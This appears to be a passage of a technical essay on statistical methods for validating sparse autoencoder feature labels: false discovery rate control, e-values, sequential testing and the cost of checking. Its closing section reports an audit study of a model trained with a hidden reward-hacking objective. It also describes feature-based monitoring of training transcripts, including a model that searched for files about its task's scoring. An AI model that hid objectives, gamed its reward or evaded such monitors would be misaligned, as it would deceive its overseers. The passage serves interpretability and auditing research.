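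The checker can roughly estimate the number of wrong labels by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. Labels exactly at the null rate have p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5, while good labels rarely have one that high. Labels far below the null rate have p-values close to 1, so the estimate will usually be too high, which makes the procedure more cautious.

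### Features that fire together

BH controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent, or if they are positively dependent in a particular sense. Roughly, a good score for one wrong label must never make good scores for other labels less likely. Grosso and colleagues explain that geneticists often rely on this condition because nearby variants on a chromosome tend to be correlated.

Feature labels probably meet the condition in some respects but not in others. Tests that use the same documents and the same judge will tend to err in the same direction. But in feature absorption, a narrow feature gains the examples that a broader one loses. No one can check every such relationship among a million features.

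The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR however the tests depend on one another. It divides $\alpha$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, which is about 14.4 for a million labels, so a 5% FDR requires running BH at 0.35%. In the running example, the pass mark rises to 78 of 82, and only about 54,000 of the 700,000 good labels pass.

Dependence also makes the FDR, which is an average over audits, less informative about any single audit. An FDR of 5% could mean that about 5% of confirmed labels are wrong in every audit, or that all of them are wrong in one audit out of 20 and none in the others. If one quirk of the judge affects thousands of similar labels, the share of confirmed labels that are wrong could vary a lot between audits.

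*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses two guarantees to limit false discoveries. One limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, for a $k$ chosen in advance. The other limits the probability that the share of discoveries that are false exceeds a set level. The method is for economists who want to know, for example, whether a treatment changed what people wrote in a survey. It records which of about 10,000 SAE features fire on each response and tests all of them together, using resampling to account for their correlations. The tests identify which features differ between groups. The features are labeled afterwards, and a judge scores the labels on separate texts, so a discovery about a feature can be correct even if its label is wrong.

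### E-values

Another way to handle dependence is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative score that averages at most 1 when the label is wrong, so a large value is evidence that the label is good.

For a null rate of 0.8 and a target of 0.9, a checker can start at 1, multiply by $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ for every match, and multiply by $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ for every mismatch. If the true recall is 80%, the average multiplier is

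$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the score doesn't grow on average. It shrinks on average if recall is lower. A score that averages at most 1 can reach 20 no more than 5% of the time, so reaching 20 is enough to confirm a single label at the 5% level. With 50 matches and 4 mismatches, the score is 22.6.

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. It then confirms the top $k$ labels. Their proof that this controls the FDR takes only a few lines. If the procedure confirms $R$ labels, each has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. The share of confirmed labels that are wrong is the sum of $1/R$ over the wrong ones, and therefore

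$$\text{FDR} \le \sum_{\text{wrong labels}} \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E]}{K} \le \frac{\alpha K_0}{K}.$$

Averages can be added whether or not the quantities depend on each other, so the proof makes no assumption about how features are related.

The table compares the procedures on the same million labels, with 82 independent examples per label and a target of 5%. The counts are expected values from the binomial distribution.

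| Procedure | Matches required, of 82 | Wrong labels confirmed | Good labels confirmed | Controls its error rate under any dependence between labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 5% test | 72 | 13,800 | 564,000 | No such guarantee |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 73 | 6,800 | 488,000 | No |
| e-BH | 76 | 410 | 193,000 | Yes |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 78 | 29 | 54,000 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | 82 | Almost none | 120 | Yes |

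e-BH confirms more than three times as many good labels as Benjamini–Yekutieli, but fewer than half as many as BH. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often ends up far below its target FDR and loses power as a result. In this example, 0.2% of the labels it confirms are wrong. Wang and Ramdas show how to raise the e-values when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known, as it is here if the examples are independent, and say that factors of 1.3 to 10 are common in simple settings.

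The choice of procedure matters most when examples are scarce. With 508 examples per label, even Bonferroni would confirm about 560,000 good labels. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-values also remain valid if the checker keeps adding examples and uses the results to decide when to stop. This can save a lot of reading.

### The best of twenty labels

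A second kind of multiplicity arises within each feature when an explainer writes several labels and the checker keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 candidate labels are all worthless, and each has an even chance of being right on any excerpt. On 20 excerpts, a given label gets 15 or more right with probability 0.021. If the candidates' results are independent, the probability that the best of them does is

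$$1 - (1 - 0.021)^{20} \approx 0.34.$$

When all of a feature's candidate labels are worthless, the best one will still typically score about 14 out of 20, or 70%. If this were true of 300,000 features, about 103,000 of them would end up with a label that scored at least 15, compared with 6,200 if the explainer had written only one label for each. Picking the best candidate inflates scores less when the candidates are similar, because they tend to be right on the same excerpts.

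Applying BH to the winners' scores doesn't solve the problem, because their p-values don't account for the other 19 attempts. The same risk applies to any method that searches for a good label. *SAGE* (2025), for example, tests and refines several explanations over repeated rounds, rather than proposing just one, as is usual. This can produce better labels, but scoring the final label on the examples that guided the search would overstate its quality.

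Yan, Oikarinen and Weng compare choosing a concept for a neuron with training a machine learning model, where the score on the examples used for choosing is like accuracy on the training data. The earlier error bounds from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, adjusted for the number of candidates, limit how far that score can be from the true accuracy. With 200 examples and 20 candidates, all 20 measured accuracies are within 0.13 of their true values with 95% probability, so the winner's true accuracy is at most 0.26 below that of the best candidate. But the best candidate may itself be poor. The bound also requires a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't cover an explainer that rewrites a label after seeing where the label failed.

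A simpler remedy is to choose the label using one set of excerpts and test it on a fresh set. Only the chosen label reaches the second test, however many candidates there were, so if that label is worthless, it has the usual 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right.

This can also take fewer readings. Testing all 20 candidates at once against a recall of 80%, with a Bonferroni correction, would require about 190 activating examples. The judge would read each one 20 times, for 3,800 readings. Choosing the winner on 50 examples and testing it on 82 others takes 1,082 readings.

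Everything that influences the label or the test has to come from the first set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes even the boundaries between weak and strong firing from the articles used to write the labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies the same rule to features, ranking candidates by their association with a physical concept on one set of events and then testing them on another. If a label fails and the explainer revises it, the new version needs new test examples, because reusing the old ones brings the problem back.

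*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its text data to train the SAEs, 20% to assign each feature a concept, and 20% to test what the feature does. A feature's concept was the next token that occurred most disproportionately when the feature fired. The researchers took the 150 features with the strongest such link from each of four SAEs, removed each feature's contribution, and measured whether the model became worse at predicting that token in particular. It did for 45% of the 405 features they could compare with a control, but for only 0.5% of control features that were about as active.

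Multiple testing can't explain that result, since about 180 of the 405 features (45%) passed, and a test with this cutoff would pass only about 10 by chance. The other 55% may still have correct concepts, because a feature can reliably fire before a token even if removing it makes little difference, for instance when other features carry the same information.

### Two procedures that tested features, not labels

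Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied FDR control to SAE features using a method called knockoffs. It creates a synthetic copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but are generated without using the answer the researcher wants to predict. A model then tries to predict the answer from the originals and copies together. Let $W_j$ be the weight it gives to feature $j$ minus the weight it gives to the copy, both taken as absolute values. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values shows roughly how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

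$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q,$$

and $q$ is the target FDR.

The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 4,096 sentences and an SAE trained on Pythia-70M. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activity. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The first claim is reasonable if the guarantee holds, but the second doesn't follow. A feature can miss the threshold because the test lacked power, or because it responds reliably to something unrelated to sentiment. Enkhbayar also reads strongly negative values of $W_j$ as signs of misleading features, although irrelevant features should produce some negative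 values by chance under this method.

The guarantee is approximate because it requires copies that match the features' joint distribution, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell curve. A bell curve fits SAE features badly because they are zero on much of the text. The results come from a single random seed. They cover only the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, so they give little information about rare features.

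*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, listed for ICML 2026) tests whether a model needs a feature. It runs the model with and without the feature, turns the differences into an e-value that grows as evidence accumulates, and applies e-BH. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (indirect object identification). At a 5% FDR, the procedure confirmed 6 of 89 candidate features in GPT-2. Knockoffs confirmed none on the same data.

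By the e-BH rule, each of the six must have had an e-value of at least $89/(0.05 \times 6)$, or about 297, which is strong evidence. The comparison with knockoffs is less informative. Because of the 1 in the numerator of the knockoff formula, the version Enkhbayar used must select either no features or at least $1/q$, which is 20 at a 5% FDR. If Khera used this version at the same level and only about six features matter, knockoffs could hardly have found them, even if the evidence for them was clear.

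Neither study tested whether a feature's label is correct. Enkhbayar's null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, and Khera's is that the model doesn't need the feature for the task. A feature labeled "plural nouns" that actually responds to insults could easily pass Enkhbayar's test. Enkhbayar says the method does not explain what the selected features represent. Khera reports that five of the six confirmed features have published interpretations that fit the task, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how often those labels match what the features fire on.

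A feature's association with a model's answers can also differ from its effect on them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used BH to select features associated with a model's answers, then removed features one at a time. In one example, chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Across four models, predictions based on association got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, were right in 91–97%. Controlling the FDR for one claim therefore does not control errors in another, so a checker who wants to control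 the FDR for labels has to apply BH to tests of the labels themselves.

### Dictionaries with known answers

Counting how many confirmed labels are wrong requires knowing the right ones, which is possible with artificial data but not with a real model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Each sample is a sum of the features present in it, so it is known exactly which features every sample contains. The features are correlated, and many are arranged in trees, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is.

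Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE unit to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the unit's firing predicted that feature. The best type of SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the known answers reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs, rather than the data, account for much of the missing accuracy.

A checker could use this setup to test an error-control procedure. From a very large sample, the checker can calculate the true recall and precision of a label such as "this unit fires when feature 812 is present". The checker would then draw a small sample, run BH or e-BH on all the units, and count how many confirmed labels are truly below the bar. Repeating this many times gives the actual FDR. The checker can adjust the strength of the correlations, and related features in the trees exclude each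 other, so the test could include the kind of competition that might break BH's guarantee.

Khera ran a smaller check of this kind on an artificial task with known answers, and the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs. That result is still consistent with up to a 26% chance of a false discovery in each run, so confirming a 5% rate would take many more runs. It also fits with e-BH being conservative.

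*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests the checking software against known answers. Its 37 tests include cases small enough to work out by hand, such as a feature that can never fire and must score exactly zero. Mistakes in the software are easy to miss in a run over a million labels, and correcting for multiple testing would not remove them.

Artificial data can't test everything. Every feature in the standard version of SynthSAEBench has a base rate of at least 1 in 2,000 samples, while most features in a large dictionary are rarer than that. The benchmark also contains no text, so it can't test for errors that arise when an explainer writes a vague label or a judge misreads one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may behave in ways no one has thought to simulate.

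A checker can test for errors by the judge as well by mixing labels swapped in from other features into a real test without marking them. If the calculated error rate is 5% but 9% of the swapped labels pass, something other than chance is letting them through. This check detects only large faults, since most swapped labels are far below any reasonable bar. It wouldn't show how often the judge confirms a label with 79% recall when the bar is 80%.

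## How should a checking budget be spread over millions of features?

To describe a dictionary as a whole, a checker can test about 400 randomly chosen features and ignore the rest. If every label needs a verdict, the checker should stop checking each one as soon as the answer is clear, and keep the most resource-intensive tests for labels that someone is about to rely on. Splitting the budget equally over all features is rarely best for either purpose.

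### What a reading costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 examples each. Embedding scoring, which only compares lists of numbers, costs about $50. Detection with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs $3,600 if the model predicts all tokens at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time.

These 2024 prices work out to about $59 per million detection readings, where a reading is one excerpt judged against one label. At that rate, 200 readings for each of a million labels cost about $12,000. As noted earlier, showing that a rare feature's label has a precision above one half requires reading 33,000 silent examples. Reading that many for each of the million labels costs about $1.9 million.

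Some prices have risen since the 2024 estimate and others have fallen. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, now lists Llama 3.1 70B at $0.72 per million tokens, about twice the price implied by that estimate, and only one provider still offers it. Its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, costs as little as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens on OpenRouter. Chen used a cheaper kind of judge called Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026).

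The table applies these prices to the token counts that Paulo and colleagues report, except for Jev, where it uses Chen's own estimate.

| Judge | Detection, 100 examples for each of 100,000 labels | Readings per label if $10,000 has to cover a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | $588 | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, now | $1,240 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, now | $180 | 560 |
| Jev | $58 | 1,700 |
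| GPT-6.2 Astra | $14,600 | 7 |

The choice of judge changes the number of readings about 250-fold, which matters far more than how those readings are divided up. A cheap judge can still work well. Chen found that, on 50 GPT-2 features, Jev had a balanced score of 0.80 on detection with the real labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones. On fuzzing, it did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, although those test items had the highlighting flaw described earlier.

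About 70% of the input tokens in detection are instructions and worked examples that are the same in every prompt. Some providers charge much less for repeated text. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $0.40 per million repeated tokens, the $14,600 would fall to about $5,500. The calculations below use the 2024 price of $59 per million readings, which is between the current prices of the two Llama models. They leave out the cost of running the model over text to find the examples.

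### Four hundred features

To estimate what share of a dictionary's labels meet some standard, a checker can draw features at random and test only those. If the true share is $\pi$, the margin of error with $F$ features is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{F}}.$$

The required sample is largest when $\pi$ is one half. A margin of 5 percentage points then takes 385 features, or about 400. The formula does not include the size of the dictionary, so 400 features are enough whether the dictionary has 65,000 features or 34 million.

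A random sample of 400 labels is small enough for the checker to test each one thoroughly. Reading 500 activating examples per label costs about $12 in total, and reading 33,000 silent examples per label costs about $780. The checker can therefore afford to measure precision for the sample, though not for a million labels. The judge's mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the cost. If it wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching excerpts, people would have to recheck about 132,000 of them.

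The sample has to include the features that are hard to test, or the result will describe only the common ones. A sample of 400 can also miss rare faults: if none of the 400 labels has a certain fault, up to 0.75% of all labels could still have it, which is 7,500 in a dictionary of a million. Getting a 5-point margin of error for each of 26 layers takes about 400 features from every layer.

An average needs even fewer readings than a share. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average recall of all labels, recall varies between labels with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and single readings of the same label vary with average variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $n$ readings for each of $F$ features, the variance of the estimate is

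$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Fn}.$$

When the total number of readings $Fn$ is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as $F$ grows, so the best design is to take one reading from each of as many features as possible. Reading one randomly drawn activating example for each of 400 features would estimate average recall to within 5 points and cost about two cents.

If each extra feature has a cost of its own, a few readings per feature are better. Let $c_f$ be the cost of adding a feature and $c_r$ the cost of a reading. The best number of readings per feature is then

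$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Writing labels costs about $200 per million features, according to Paulo and colleagues, so writing one label costs about the same as 3.4 readings. If recall averages 80% and has a standard deviation of 15 points between labels, the formula gives about 4.6 readings per feature. The very small tests described earlier are therefore close to the best design for comparing dictionaries, although they cannot confirm any single label.

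The harmonic mean score that Wang and colleagues use for chunk-level SAEs can be too low on average when it is calculated from only four active contexts. For a label that matches half of the active contexts and no inactive ones, the true harmonic mean is 0.667, but samples of four give an average of 0.627. Adding more contexts per feature removes this bias, but adding more features does not.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on the same trade-off, using people's judgments of 80 units in a vision model. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from the full data. The average score varied by 0.014 when they kept 30 units with all their judgments, and by 0.028 when they kept all 80 units but used only one image and three trials for each. With ten images and one trial for each unit, it varied by 0.008. The designs used different numbers of judgments, so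 the pilot doesn't settle which is more efficient. The paper's better reason for spreading its main experiment over as many features as possible is that the 80 units are only a sample of a much larger population.

### Precise averages of uncertain scores

When Chanin reran SAEBench's label test, the averages over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of 0.004. This implies a standard deviation of $0.004 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.13$ for a single feature's score.

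When Chanin reused the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, which suggests that most of the variation came from sampling different features. In three other SAEs, the drop was smaller or absent. With only five runs each, these standard deviations are uncertain by about a factor of two.

This uncertainty is also why two SAEs have to differ by 0.016 when each is tested once. If the standard deviation were known to be 0.004, a difference of 0.011 would be enough. By Chanin's formula, testing each SAE five times would reduce the required difference to about 0.006.

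A precise average can still be a poor measure of label quality. In a smaller version of the test with 200 features, an SAE with random weights averaged 0.694, and the real one averaged 0.790. As calculated earlier, a label that fits no text can score 0.71 on this test, so most of the 0.790 is not evidence that the labels are good.

Chanin also trained each of four variants of one SAE design three times. Label scores varied much more between training runs and between checkpoints than between variants. A researcher who trains each variant once and compares the average scores may be measuring random variation in training, no matter how many features the test covers.

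### Counting features or firings

An average over features gives equal weight to a feature that fires on every page and one that fires once in ten million tokens. Someone reading the labels of the features that fire on a text will mostly see common features, so an average over firings is more relevant to them.

Average recall over features can differ widely from average recall over firings. Suppose 10% of features produce 90% of all firings, and their labels have a recall of 60%, while the other features' labels have a recall of 90%. The average over features is 87%, which describes the dictionary as a catalogue. But a user sees individual firings, and a randomly chosen firing matches its label only 63% of the time.

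A checker can estimate the second by drawing firings at random from the record of the text pass and comparing the excerpt around each one with that feature's label. About 400 firings give a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

Drawing features instead and then weighting them by firing rate is wasteful, because 90% of the readings go to features that account for 10% of the answer. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the best split. If group $h$ has weight $W_h$ in the average, a standard deviation of $S_h$ between readings, and a cost of $c_h$ per reading, its number of readings should be proportional to

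$$\frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

In the example, if every reading costs the same, the best split gives the common features about 94% of the readings. Splitting the readings equally over features needs nearly nine times as many for the same margin of error. Drawing firings at random needs only about 5% more readings than the best split and requires no planning.

Neyman allocation helps much less when groups differ mainly in label quality. Suppose a score that takes little compute sorts labels into a group of 800,000, of which 90% are good, and a group of 200,000, of which 50% are good. Sampling each group in proportion to its size requires testing 17% fewer labels than ignoring the groups. Neyman allocation reduces the number tested by only another 5%.

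### Stopping when the answer is clear

Judging a single label requires reading many examples, but some labels need fewer than others. If a label fails on four of its first five examples, reading another 23 is a waste of money. The sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s provides a rule for when to stop reading, with known error rates.

Take the earlier task of telling a label with 90% recall from one with 70%. The checker starts with a score of 1. A match is $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ times as likely under the higher recall, so each match multiplies the score by 1.29. A mismatch is a third as likely, so each mismatch divides the score by 3. To confirm a poor label at most about 5% of the time and a good one about 80% of the time, Wald's limits are

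$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 0.21.$$

The checker confirms the label when the score reaches 16, rejects it when the score falls to 0.21, and otherwise reads another example. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that without the lower limit, this would be a test based on e-values.

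The average number of readings follows from the logarithm of the score. For a good label, each reading changes it on average by

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116.$$

For a good label, the test ends near $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ with probability 0.8 and near $\ln 0.21 \approx -1.56$ with probability 0.2, so the average end point is 1.91. Dividing this by the average change per reading, 0.116, gives about 16 readings. For a poor label, the average end point is $-1.34$ and the average change per reading is $-0.154$, which gives about 9 readings. The formula for a fixed sample gave 26 in both cases.

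This derivation ignores that the score jumps past its limits. An unbroken run of matches must reach twelve to confirm a label, for example, because eleven leave the score just below 16. An exact calculation gives about 20 readings for a good label and 12 for a poor one. The test then confirms 87% of good labels and 4.6% of poor ones, nearly the same as the exact fixed test with 28 examples. It therefore uses about 30% fewer readings than the fixed test for good labels and nearly 60% fewer for poor ones. Terrible labels need even fewer, about three readings to reject one with 30% recall.

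The judge should read excerpts in small batches. EleutherAI's tests put five excerpts in each prompt. Sending them one at a time would repeat the instructions five times as often and make each reading nearly four times as expensive. The checker can update the score after each batch instead of after each excerpt, though this takes a few extra readings per label.

A label with 80% recall, halfway between the test's two recalls, takes about 20 readings to check and passes about a third of the time. The checker has to decide before testing whether passing such labels is acceptable.

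### Intervals that allow constant checking

Some checkers want an interval for the recall, not just a verdict, and want to look at the results as they come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a method for this, although for a different kind of claim. The paper tests explanations of a network's internal workings, for example by swapping internal values between two runs and measuring whether a simplified network gives the same answer as the original. Each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and the aim is to bound the average score. Recall is also an average of such scores, so the same statistics apply.

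The method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however often the experimenter checks the results. Asiaee compares two versions. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that scores vary as much as they could. The second adapts to the variation in the data. It bets against each possible average as scores arrive and excludes an average once those bets have multiplied the starting money by 20.

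| Claim tested | Trials, Hoeffding | Trials, betting |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned image classifier agrees with the original at least 90% of the time | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged image classifier agrees with the original at least 90% of the time | 1,219 | 93 |
| Group of 13 components in GPT-2 restores at least 90% of a behavior | 1,875 | 102 |

The choice of interval made a 13- to 18-fold difference on these claims. But the 64 trials are also more than twice the 29 consecutive matches that are enough to show a recall above 90% when the sample size is fixed in advance. Part of the reason is that the method caps each bet at a fixed amount. Against an agreement rate of 90%, each success can then increase the money by at most 5%, so multiplying it by 20 takes at least 62 successes. Wald's test is better for a single yes-or-no question.

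Asiaee also tried directing the trials toward likely failures, which was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that they were rare. To keep the estimate correct, the method draws 70% of trials from the original distribution and weights the results, so no trial counts more than 1.43 times its normal amount. For the pruned classifier, this raised the number of trials from 64 to 131. The classifier agreed with the unpruned one 99% of the time, so there were few failures to find, and the weights only added variation.

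### What a weak first screen loses

A popular idea is to score every label with a cheap method and spend the rest of the money on the labels that score well. EleutherAI proposes using cheap methods to map out features and more expensive ones for the details. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to broadly separate good labels from bad ones.

The loss depends on how well the cheap score tracks quality. Suppose the checker keeps the half of the labels with the highest cheap scores, aiming to retain the better half by quality. If both measures follow a bell curve, a score unrelated to quality retains 50% of the better labels. An embedding score, which has a rank correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, retains about 61%. Detection retains 71% and fuzzing 75%. Discarding half the labels by embedding score would therefore lose almost 40% of the better ones to save a few hundred dollars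 per hundred thousand labels.

A short detection test makes a better screen if it removes only clear failures. Suppose the judge reads ten activating examples and the checker drops any label with fewer than seven matches. This cutoff removes 83% of labels with 50% recall and only about 1% of labels with 90% recall. With the earlier judge that misses a tenth of true matches, the same cutoff removes about 10% of labels with 90% recall, so it should be lower.

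Screening also wastes evidence if the second test ignores the first result. Brannath and Fischer describe designs from clinical trials that combine the two stages. In the simplest, the checker multiplies the p-value from the first set of examples by the p-value from a fresh second set, and confirms the label if the product is at most 0.0087. A label with a p-value of 0.10 in the first stage then needs one of 0.087 or less in the second. The checker can choose the size of the second sample after seeing the first result and still keep the overall error rate at or below 5%.

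Wald's test combines the two stages automatically, since it drops bad labels quickly and keeps every reading. A separate screen is useful mainly when the next step, such as reading 33,000 silent examples, takes far more work than the one before.

Successive halving is a more aggressive scheme that gives every candidate a few samples, drops the worse half, and repeats. It would suit someone looking for the ten best-labeled features about chemistry, but not someone who needs a fair assessment of every label. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) tested it on neural networks that plan delivery routes, where extra samples improve each plan. In its best setting, halving did no better than a single reallocation at the start, and with one network it did clearly worse than an equal split. It concentrated the budget on 30 to 60 of 240 problems, while the aim was to improve the total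 over all of them.

### Checking a label when someone needs it

Most labels in a large dictionary may never matter. If researchers rely on only 5,000 out of a million, testing the precision of those 5,000 with 33,000 silent examples each costs about $9,700. Testing all one million the same way costs $1.9 million.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) took this approach. The researchers first identified 540 features that respond to particular languages, then had GPT-4.1 label and score only those. Scoring used 100 examples for detection and 100 for fuzzing, and it cost $45 of the roughly $50 total, or about 8.3 cents per feature. Scoring a million features at that rate would have cost about $83,000.

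Checking on demand also makes much deeper investigations possible. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that uses about 758,000 tokens per feature to study both what activates the feature and what it does to the model's output. On 100 features, the agent's descriptions of what activates them scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent that used slightly more tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, one feature would cost at least $6, which is reasonable for a feature at the center of a paper, but a million features would cost at least $6 million.

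Checking labels on demand relies on firings saved during the original pass over the text. Without them, checking a rare feature would take another pass over millions of tokens. It also needs fresh examples, because people tend to pick features with striking labels, which are more likely than average to be wrong labels that looked right by chance.

### A million features and $10,000

At $59 per million readings, $10,000 buys 170 million readings. Splitting them equally among a million labels gives each label 170 readings, for example 85 of activating examples and 85 of silent ones.

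Suppose 600,000 labels have a recall of 90%, 200,000 have 80% and 200,000 have 50%, and the checker wants to confirm labels with a recall above 80%. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that every feature fires often enough to supply the examples. The earlier test with 82 activating examples would confirm about 484,000 of the labels with 90% recall and 9,000 of those with 80%. The 85 silent examples would add very little, because even if none of them matched the label, the label of a feature that fires on one excerpt in 10,000 could still have a precision as low as 0.25%.

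A staged plan starts by using Wald's test on every label to distinguish 90% recall from 80%. Allowing for jumps past the test's stopping limits, it takes about 60 readings for labels with 90% recall, just under 40 for those with 80%, and six or seven for those with 50%. With batches of five, the total is about 46 million readings, compared with 82 million for the fixed test. The test would confirm about 510,000 good labels and 10,000 labels with 80% recall, so about 2% of the confirmed labels would be below standard.

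Each confirmed label is then tested on 50 hard negatives to find labels that are too broad. To estimate precision, the cheap judge reads 33,000 random silent examples for each of 400 randomly chosen features, and later for any label that someone wants to use. GPT-6.2 Astra rereads the examples that the cheap judge accepts. If there are about 330 per label, this adds around 48 cents to the $1.94 for the first reading. People then need to look only at the examples that both models accept.

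| Step | Labels | Readings per label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test of recall | 1,000,000 | 46 on average | $2,700 |
| Hard negatives | 520,000 | 50 | $1,530 |
| Precision, random sample | 400 | 33,000 | $970 |
| Precision, on demand | 1,900 | 33,000 | $4,600 |
| Total | | | $9,800 |

The staged plan confirms slightly more labels than the equal split while using a little over half as many activating examples. Its larger advantage is that it measures precision, which the equal split leaves unknown for every rare feature's label. The staged plan estimates how common good precision is in the whole dictionary and tests the precision of 1,900 labels that people use. For features that fire on fewer than one excerpt in 10,000, though, 33,000 silent examples are too few, and the tests would need proportionally more.

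Mistakes by the judge would change these amounts. With the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of matches and 5% of non-matches, labels with 80% and 90% recall would appear to have 73% and 81.5%. Telling them apart takes nearly twice as many readings, so the first step would cost about $5,000 and leave enough to check only about 1,000 labels on demand. The checker should try the first step on a few hundred random labels before committing the money, because the savings from the sequential test depend on the mix of good and bad labels. The first step would cost about $3,600 if nearly all the labels had 90% recall, and well under $2,000 if most had 50%.

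## What can an audit conclude from partly checked labels?

Even a well-spent budget leaves most labels only partly checked. An auditor can still use them to find text worth reading, because a wrong label does little harm when a person reads the text. It is much harder to conclude that a model shows no sign of deception, because that depends on how often the chosen features fire when deception is present. An auditor can't measure this by checking only examples where the features fire.

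### Features in audits so far

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included examining SAE features, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and searching the training data. The organizers knew the objective, so they could tell if a misleading label had led a team astray. Auditors of commercial models have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

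Developers describe those audits in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on the model's internal workings. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists SAE features among its practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

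The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives more detail. Anthropic used features to monitor transcripts from the model's training:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to identify features for chosen concepts, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Researchers added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
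2. For a sample of transcripts, they recorded each feature's strongest activation and flagged those in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, for instance because the model was writing fiction about the concept.
4. They filtered the rest for notable behavior and read the most concerning groups themselves.

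In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. The card illustrates such features with the texts that activate them most strongly and the output words they promote, but does not give their label recall, false-positive rate or label precision. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same monitoring method.

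### When a deception feature fires

An auditor can conclude from a feature's firing that deception is present only if the feature's label has high recall on the kind of text being audited. A feature's strongest examples in a general dataset might all be about deceit, while its firings in a coding agent's transcripts are about something else. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If all 29 transcripts in a sample match the label, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall among flagged transcripts is above 90%.

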